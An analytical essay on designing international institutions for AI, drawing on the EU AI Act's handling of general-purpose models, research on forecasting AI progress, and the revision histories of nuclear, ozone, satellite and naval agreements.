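The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft treated AI much as European law treats machinery or toys, under which the maker states what a product is for, checks it against technical standards and sells it. The rules for an AI system depended on its purpose. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or assessing people for credit. Chatbot makers had to ensure people were told they were talking to a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to label it. Most other systems faced no new duties.

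This assumed that every AI system has a purpose its maker can state. A general-purpose model can write a poem, sort CVs or plan a chemistry experiment, so it has no single purpose to state. Under the draft, a small firm that used such a model to sort CVs would have been responsible for the model's training data and reliability, which the firm could not check. The model's developer could have avoided the high-risk duties by not naming a high-risk purpose.

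The drafters had some warning, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. EU governments began adding text on general-purpose systems late in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but the subject became urgent only after ChatGPT's success. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for the underlying models in November 2023, and negotiators reached an agreement that December.

The final law, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Their developers must document how they built a model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations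 poses such a risk. The drafters had to keep their original way of sorting AI and add a second, based on what a model can do.

### What Europe has since delayed or changed

Two years later the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | In the 2024 law | As of December 2026 |
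|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the law's list, such as hiring and credit | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale by that date had until 2 December 2026 |
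| Training staff to understand AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support it |
| Banned practices | Eight | Nine |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Same dates |

The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the amending law, such systems had spread since 2024. With this ban, lawmakers reacted to a specific product after it had caused harm.

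The high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards firms needed to show compliance were not ready, and some countries had not set up the authorities to check them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time.

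The chapter on general-purpose models, a late addition, took effect on schedule, while the part the Commission had planned since 2021 did not. Foresight seems to have had little to do with this. Only a few companies develop the largest models, and they can follow a code of practice, which officials could finish faster than formal standards. But the code gives them less legal protection, because only a formal standard creates a presumption that a firm has complied.

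### How far ahead people can see

Both sets of rules depended on long forecasts. The seabed ceiling could have lasted 25 years, and the last high-risk rules of the AI Act will apply seven years after the Commission drafted them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is a leading researcher on such forecasts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock began in the 1980s after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War.

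Over two decades Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and compared them with events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently accurate and predicted events 300 days ahead better than ordinary forecasters did at 100 days. But most of those questions covered a year or less. In *Superforecasting* (2015) Tetlock and Dan Gardner noted that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study fell towards chance as their forecasts approached about five years ahead.

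Some things stay predictable for longer than others. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts about slow-changing subjects, made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A designer therefore can't apply a single time limit to every forecast.

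The forecasting record on AI is worse than the general record in one respect, because most of the errors are in the same direction, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

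| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 (median) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |
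| Most members of a forecasting panel | By the end of 2026 AI could do, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours | It could by April |
| Todd, more bullish than most of the panel | AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94 per cent by September |
| AI company leaders | Various advances within six months | They generally took six to eighteen months |

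In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3 per cent and the AI specialists 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One event cannot prove that a low probability was wrong, but both groups also gave low probabilities to rapid progress on other tests, and it happened there too.

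Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. But the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. They also expected AI to be better at mathematics by the end of 2025 than Todd's panel expected it to be by the end of 2026, so forecasts depend on who makes them as well as how far ahead they look.

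Assessments of AI experts' forecasts differ. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall sense of the pace "just right". But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. European lawmakers were rewriting the AI Act during those years.

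AI may help designers foresee more. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this ability carries over to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Treaty designers most need answers to these questions, because they want to know what companies and governments would do if a rule existed.

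### Products and conditions

Designers might only need to forecast broad conditions, not specific products. A product forecast is a prediction of what people will build and roughly when, such as nickel mines on the seabed by the 1980s. Conditions might include technology changing faster than treaties do, or companies gaining powers that only states used to have. Much of the advice to design AI institutions early depends on the assumption that conditions are easier to foresee than products.

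The seabed case gives this idea some support. The negotiators expected a few companies from rich countries to control the technology and poorer countries to need partners, and that is still largely true. They also got the long-term growth of nickel demand about right. Their worst technical mistake was about the product.

They also misjudged a broad condition. In 1974 the General Assembly had called for a New International Economic Order, in which governments would manage trade in raw materials for the benefit of poorer countries. They wrote Part XI expecting governments to keep pursuing this kind of planning. By 1994 governments nearly everywhere had moved towards markets, a change no one could have predicted from nickel statistics, and the new agreement cited it as a reason for rewriting the rules.

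The AI Act is clearer evidence against the idea that general conditions are easier to predict. The Commission foresaw some products well, and its 2021 draft included both chatbots and deepfakes. It also foresaw that employers and banks would use AI to make decisions about people. But it missed a more general condition, that a new kind of company would supply a single model on which thousands of other firms would build their products.

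In both cases the designers predicted products and conditions well when an existing trend continued and badly when something changed in kind. Todd's scoring fits this pattern, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and so expected things to go on much as before.

Broad forecasts can also look better than they are, because they are harder to prove wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the early part of their own detailed scenario of AI progress. Measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent, while most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. That suggests general foresight is easier, but they were grading their own predictions, and descriptions leave more room for generous grading than numbers do. Wording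 can also affect forecasts greatly. The survey that Asterisk examined asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The first group's answers pointed to about 45 years and the second's to about 120, although the questions mean almost the same thing.

Correctly forecasting a condition helps only if designers turn the forecast into a rule that works. The Commission knew that AI was moving fast and wanted its definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Yet it left the details to standards bodies that took more than three years to publish the first text. The draft Act also let the Commission add new high-risk uses, but only within eight areas already listed, and this power did not help with a model that had no particular use.

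Rules written in general terms can cover too much. Chesterman gives examples of laws that were too specific, such as maritime rules that defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and so did not fit ships without crews. But he also cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which was so broad that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison. A law on AI that covered every possible system and developer would have included general-purpose models from the start, but also much software that nobody needed to regulate.

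## Can an institution be built to change? Nuclear, ozone and satellite agreements

The seabed treaty and the AI Act both relied on forecasts that proved wrong, and governments could correct the rules only by negotiating new law. Some institutions have an easier procedure for changing their rules built in. States have amended the UN Charter only five times in eighty years, but the parties to some treaties can tighten a limit at an annual meeting.

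Founders can choose from several devices for this, and can combine them:

| Device | How it works | If members disagree about a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Members bind themselves for a set number of years, then decide whether to continue | Depends on the text, which may be unclear |
| Scheduled review | Members meet on set dates to examine how the rules are working | The old rules continue |
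| Scientific panel | Experts report on set dates on whether the rules still fit the evidence | The old rules continue, but everyone can see the evidence |
| Majority adjustment | A large majority can change certain numbers or dates for all members | The majority prevails if it is large enough |
| Interim agreement | Members start under temporary rules while they negotiate permanent ones | The temporary rules usually continue |
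| Escape clause | A member may suspend an obligation for a time, on set conditions | That member can act alone |
| Automatic expiry | The rules end on a set date unless members renew them | The rules end |

When members of an agreement deadlock, its rules either continue or expire. The members who prefer that outcome can get it by refusing to negotiate, so the others have to persuade them. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

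### How often to renegotiate

An invented example shows why the cost of revision matters. Suppose a rule is worth 10 to its members in its first year and 2 less each year after that, as the technology moves away from what the drafters had in mind. Renegotiation restores the full value but costs 12. If members renegotiate every n years, the rule's average value per year is

10 − d(n − 1)/2 − c/n

where d is the yearly loss and c is the cost of renegotiating.

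| Renegotiate every | Loss 2, cost 12 | Loss 8, cost 12 | Loss 8, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 years | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 years | 4 | −5 | −2.75 |
| 5 years | 3.6 | −8.4 | −6.6 |

When change is slow, renegotiating every three or four years works best and gives members an average net benefit of 4 a year. If the rule loses 8 a year instead, even the best schedule averages 0, so members would do as well with no rule. If each renegotiation then reduces the benefit by only 3, renegotiating every year becomes best, with an average of 7. Easier renegotiation also helps when change is slow, but it raises the best average only from 4 to 7.5.

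When change is fast, making an agreement easy to revise therefore matters more than revising it often. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would quickly lose value as training gets more efficient, and renegotiating a full treaty each time would be too burdensome. The risk that talks will collapse, which the example leaves out, is another drawback of renegotiation.

### Koremenos on treaties that let states learn

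In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) models when states choose to renegotiate a treaty. Two states do not know how the treaty will divide its benefits between them, and they can find out only by trying it. They can sign for two periods, or sign for one and renegotiate before the second.

Suppose a treaty produces benefits of 100 a year and will turn out to give one country 80 and the other 20. Over two years without renegotiation, a country gets either 160 or 40. If the two meet after the first year and restore an equal split, it gets either 130 or 70. The average is 100 either way, but renegotiation raises the worst outcome from 40 to 70. A government that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat lower average for that protection, and would give up more if the possible outcomes were further apart.

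The model also predicts that renegotiation is less useful when many other things affect the results, because governments cannot tell whether the treaty or something else caused an unequal outcome, and so learn little from a trial period. In a longer version of the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states sign one fixed-term agreement, after which they know enough to sign a permanent one.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, experience resolves uncertainty, but each new generation of AI may create more. States also renegotiate based on what they have learned, with no change in their bargaining power, whereas a country that had pulled far ahead in AI would probably demand better terms.

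Fixed terms can still help when bargaining power changes, as they did in the coffee trade. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares of coffee exports, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a permanent agreement would have made the dispute over quotas impossible to settle. Governments signed a temporary one and renegotiated it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 per cent to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused a permanent agreement too, because it disliked cartels and joined only to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War. A government that is reluctant to bind itself on AI might accept a five-year agreement more readily than a permanent one.

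To see what states usually do, Koremenos drew a random sample from the treaties that governments register with the United Nations. The sample now has 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. At least two researchers, working independently, answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement (Koremenos 2009, *The Continent of International Law*). A separate group judged what problems the states had faced, so that knowing a treaty's design would not influence that judgement.

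The group found high uncertainty about future conditions, or about how the agreement would work, in 60 per cent of the 234 agreements. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), which used an earlier version of the sample, found that states used fixed terms more when uncertainty was high and they disliked risk, and less when fixed terms were burdensome. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the project, reports that more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Another chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), reports that 70 per cent of the agreements let members withdraw and 19 per cent had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements had no end date, no escape clause and no right to withdraw.

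So most treaties are easier to leave or replace than the UN Charter is to amend. But many are small agreements between two countries, such as the four deals under which the United States sent surplus cotton and other goods to Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s. Renewing one of those is far easier than reopening a treaty with a hundred members. The sample also shows what governments choose, but doesn't prove that their choices make treaties work better.

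Learning can even destroy an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two parties who can leave at any time and do not know which of them the agreement favours. A party leaves once it is fairly sure that it is the loser. In the model, such agreements can end too early or last too long, and vaguer terms make them last longer by slowing the learning. Koremenos's states avoid this problem if they can agree on a new division before the loser leaves.

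### The nuclear treaty: a trial period, then permanence

Koremenos's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The United States and the Soviet Union initially proposed a treaty with no end date. Italy and West Germany were among those that objected, because they did not know how it would affect their nuclear industries or European integration. The compromise was an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. Members could also hold a review conference every five years.

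The text did not fully settle what would happen next. Some developing countries maintained that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, argued in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that the wording and negotiating history showed otherwise. Drafters of a fixed term can avoid such a dispute by stating plainly what happens if members do not decide.

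In May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. By then they had learned that it did not obstruct European integration, and many other early fears had faded. This is close to what Koremenos's model predicts. But members still disagreed about disarmament, and once the treaty was permanent, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

The five-yearly reviews have not replaced that pressure. No conference since 2010, including the one in 2026, has produced a comprehensive final document, according to *No outcome no excuse*, from the German political foundation FES. The paper attributes this to conflict between the great powers and to the imbalance between strict demands on countries without nuclear weapons and slow disarmament by those with them. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* explains that the conferences work by consensus,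 which disputes routinely block. The Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that the preparatory meetings have never produced the agreed recommendations they are supposed to.

The inspections changed far more than the treaty did. In the treaty's first two decades, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Iraq, a member, secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers.

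The IAEA's board then confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, admit inspectors at short notice and let them take samples that can reveal secret work. Nobody had to amend the treaty, because it left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

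The drawback is that each country can refuse the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it. The IAEA's flexibility let it improve its inspections, but it could not impose them on the countries that worried other members most.

The treaty's withdrawal clause had a similar drawback. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its highest interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and *Networked Nonproliferation* finds that states facing more severe threats have been less likely to sign. Easy exit terms were therefore not enough to attract the states that felt they needed the bomb most. Even so, *A Stress Test for the NPT* (Scheinman, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons would almost certainly have spread more widely without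 the treaty. That is plausible, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine do today.

### The ozone treaty: numbers that members can change

Governments have corrected the Montreal Protocol of 1987 faster. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not established how much of the damage over Antarctica CFCs had caused, and industry did not have substitutes for every use. The first limits were a compromise, and later evidence showed that they were too weak.

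| Year agreed | Rule for the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut use to half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| 1990 | End use by 2000 |
| 1992 | End use by 1996 |

Within five years, governments had replaced a partial cut with a complete phase-out that would take effect before the original cut was due. The procedure has four steps:

1. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years.
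2. Members propose an adjustment to the limits or dates for a chemical that the protocol already covers.
3. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries.
4. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, with no new ratification.

The members have always adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because a country that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out. The double majority protects poorer countries, which also received later deadlines and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for new equipment.

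Adding a new chemical is harder because it needs an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States did not ratify the Kigali amendment on hydrofluorocarbons until 2022, six years after governments adopted it. So founders can make routine changes easy while requiring fresh consent for anything that widens a treaty's scope. The civil aviation organisation makes a similar distinction between its technical annexes and its main treaty.

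The protocol has been unusually successful. It has eliminated about 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances it was written to control, and in 2022 the scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Continued monitoring has also helped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

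A similar procedure could let governments lower a computing threshold for AI or add a required test each year. But the ozone panels had advantages that an AI panel would lack. They could measure the chemicals and the damage, and the same few chemicals mattered for decades. Companies that had developed substitutes also stood to profit from stricter limits. An AI panel might struggle to agree on what to measure, and few AI developers would gain from a rule that slowed them all.

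### Intelsat: starting before the permanent terms were ready

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, began under rules its founders expected to replace. Eleven governments signed interim agreements in August 1964, the year before the first commercial communications satellite went into orbit.

The interim terms favoured the United States, which was far ahead in the technology. Comsat, a company that Congress had created, managed the system and started with 61 per cent of the ownership and votes. Its share would shrink as others joined but could not fall below half. European governments accepted these terms partly because the agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and they hoped to have better technology and more influence by then.

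Formal talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, based each member's share on its use of the satellites and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat, and the United States gave up control of an organisation it had largely built.

It did so even though the interim rules had no expiry date and would have continued until permanent ones replaced them. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled most of the stations and telephone networks outside the United States. A system that connected only Americans would have been worth much less. The country that leads in AI does not depend on others in this way, because its models are useful at home even if no one else joins. It would need some other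 reason to make concessions later under an interim AI agreement, such as access to chips, markets or electricity that other members controlled.

Intelsat's permanent form did not last either. Fibre-optic cables and private satellites brought competition, and in 2001 the members turned the operating business into a private company. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer and remote countries.

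### Which organisations survive

A larger set of cases gives a less encouraging picture of flexibility. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 39 per cent of them (218) no longer existed. The defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than 20.

Only four organisations ended because their founding treaty expired. Members formally dissolved 58, merged 40 into other bodies and let 48 become inactive. Successors replaced another 61, as the UN replaced the League of Nations. States sometimes replace an organisation that is too hard to reform, so some of these endings were a form of revision.

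Organisations with many members and a worldwide reach lasted longest, and technical bodies did better than security ones. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, nineteen were technical and two dealt with security. All but two of the technical ones survived the First World War and its aftermath, while both security ones failed. On average, the survivors had started the war with twice as many members as the organisations that failed. A large membership may protect an organisation, but successful organisations also attract members, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that these two effects cannot be fully separated using the figures.

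In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) examined 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 to test how flexibility affects survival. They recorded whether each founding treaty allowed withdrawal, had an amendment or expiry clause, left the mandate vague, or permitted majority voting. They estimated how each feature affected the risk that an organisation would cease to exist in a given year, accounting for wars, economic decline and other pressures.

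Withdrawal and amendment clauses made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived, and neither did a vague mandate. Majority voting helped only after about ten years. Before that, organisations that used it were more likely to die. A large staff was the clearest protection. Only four organisations with more than 50 employees died, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council.

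Employees can find new work or money for an organisation. Debre and Dijkstra mention the IMF's staff, who helped give it a new role after the financial crisis of 2008. But governments also pay for large staffs at organisations they already value, so a large staff may be a sign of government support rather than the cause of survival. The data are also rough, with exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations.

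One of the four large institutions that did not survive, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked in a field close to AI. It helped governments use computers. Despite its large staff, its members closed it after the field changed quickly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, began to compete with it.

These findings do not refute Koremenos, who studied agreements, most of them without an organisation to run them. A fixed-term agreement may also end because it has done its job. And Debre and Dijkstra coded each clause only as present or absent, so the UN Charter's amendment procedure looks much the same in their data as one that members can use easily. Their study does show that a flexibility clause in a treaty is not enough to keep an organisation alive.

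An institution can also survive without doing anything useful. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950. About 52 per cent were working, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which still existed but did very little. Gray links an organisation's activity to its ability to attract talented staff and let them make policy on their own. An AI body might struggle to attract such staff, since the companies it oversaw could pay them far more.

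### Strong members and weak rules

Any procedure that lets members correct a rule also lets them weaken it, and powerful members are best placed to do so. The Montreal Protocol banned most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in industrial countries from 2005, but allowed exemptions where farmers had no workable alternative. For 2005, the United States won exemptions equal to more than a third of what it had used in 1991. A small country could hardly have won exemptions on that scale. The exemptions later shrank to almost nothing, which limited the damage.

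A powerful member can also leave, or threaten to leave, to get the changes it wants. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations tend to survive the departure of a leading regional power, and that many such powers return, often after reforms. Some of those reforms may have been overdue, while others may have been concessions to keep a member the organisation needed.

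One remedy is to let members suspend their obligations at a cost. In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner model governments that face unexpected pressure at home to raise trade barriers. They find that an escape clause makes cooperation last longer if members agree beforehand on a cost for using it. If the cost is too low, governments will use the clause whenever they like, and if it is too high, they may break the agreement instead. For AI, the right cost would be hard to set, because a country that suspended a safety rule for a year might gain a lead that no later payment could undo.

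Another remedy is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country's new pledge is supposed to go further than its last. But the United States has left that agreement twice, so such a rule constrains only the members that stay. A rule that is hard to loosen could also preserve a mistake, such as the earlier advice that AI models should train on safety research. AI companies' voluntary conditional commitments have the opposite weakness, because each company can loosen its own.

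Founders can limit both dangers by deciding separately how hard each part should be to change. For AI, technical thresholds and test methods would need frequent adjustment, while the right to inspect should be harder to remove, because a member with something to hide would want to remove it first. Voting power is the hardest part to get right, because the strongest members can take more of it if it is easy to change, and the founders may keep it long after they have lost their strength if it is fixed, as they have in the Security Council. Intelsat's founders dealt with this by setting a date for proposals on new terms while the organisation was still small, before members had grown used to the old ones.

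## Do crises produce good institutions?

An easily corrected treaty is no use until governments adopt it, and Chatham House thinks that rapid progress on AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That view could be wrong if governments sometimes act without one. Even if a crisis is necessary, the institutions that governments build afterwards may work badly.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that democracies wait for disasters comes from American storms, floods and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They gathered the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, and data on disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years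 before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The two researchers compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that often floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and money for clearing debris won none. An international institution pays nobody directly, so governments may get little credit for creating one, even after a disaster.

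Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth, by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles:

1. A 1 per cent increase in spending went with 0.105 per cent less damage.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it was about $49.4 million.
3. Spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 per cent increase cost $6.7 million.
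4. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Assuming 6 per cent wear a year and a 4 per cent interest rate, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent. This figure is rough, because statistical uncertainty means the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

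The voting result also appears outside the United States. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French towns with prevention plans suffered less financial damage from disasters, but that voters did not reward the mayors responsible.

Voters may still want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 per cent would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Prevention stayed ahead after respondents read arguments for both. It is easy to favour prevention in a survey, but American ballot measures on disaster prevention have also passed as often as others. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about preparation, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. They also cite research showing that state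 legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

If this explanation is right, disasters are not the only way to win support for preparation. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) also suggests this, because it linked opposition to a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Governments could try to make preparation more visible. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

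### The naval treaty of 1922

Cost can also push governments to act, as in Leicht's example of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. Cheating would have been difficult, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

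No new disaster had prompted the talks, but the First World War had ended only three years earlier and had left Britain with debts that made the naval arms race unaffordable. The treaty is therefore only weak evidence that states will agree without a catastrophe.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had mixed results. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed by building more of them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. Still, the treaty limited the most expensive ships for nearly fifteen years, longer than some agreements made after disasters have lasted.

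### Five months after Chernobyl

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it, while fallout spread across Europe. Five months later, governments adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on emergency help. They could move this fast because much of the work had been done before the accident.

| Date | Step |
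|---|---|
| June 1982 | Experts advise the IAEA that neighbouring countries need arrangements for nuclear emergencies |
| January 1984 | The IAEA publishes guidelines on emergency help |
| January 1985 | It publishes guidelines on which accidents to report and how |
| 26 April 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor explodes |
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's board calls for two binding agreements |
| 21 July to 15 August 1986 | Experts from 62 countries draft them |
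| 26 September 1986 | Governments adopt both, and 50 countries sign at once |
| 27 October 1986 | The reporting convention takes effect |

Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had worked on the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines recommended reporting any release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". The convention used the same test and made reporting compulsory. When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, what difference that would have made in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

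The negotiators also saved time by leaving out issues they disagreed on. The convention does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to report serious ones voluntarily. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, and the conference referred that proposal to the IAEA's board. The Soviet Union refused to discuss paying for contaminated food in western Europe. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

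GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, points out that neither agreement deals with preventing accidents. Governments adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

The reporting rule might not have worked in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay on officials who had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that the fallout would cross borders. If he was right, the same officials might have decided that the accident did not meet the convention's test, which each country applies to its own accidents. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no government reported an accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's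 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organisations. The number is high partly because joining requires little.

### Banking rules after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis also hit a field that already had institutions. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and regulators agree standards for banks, dated from 1974. In 2010 it raised the shareholders' money that a bank should hold from 2 per cent to 7 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued that banks needed far more, between 20 and 30 per cent of total assets. The leaders of the G20 turned a small forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and gave it a broader role. But they created no global regulator, and Basel standards bind a bank only after its government puts them into law.

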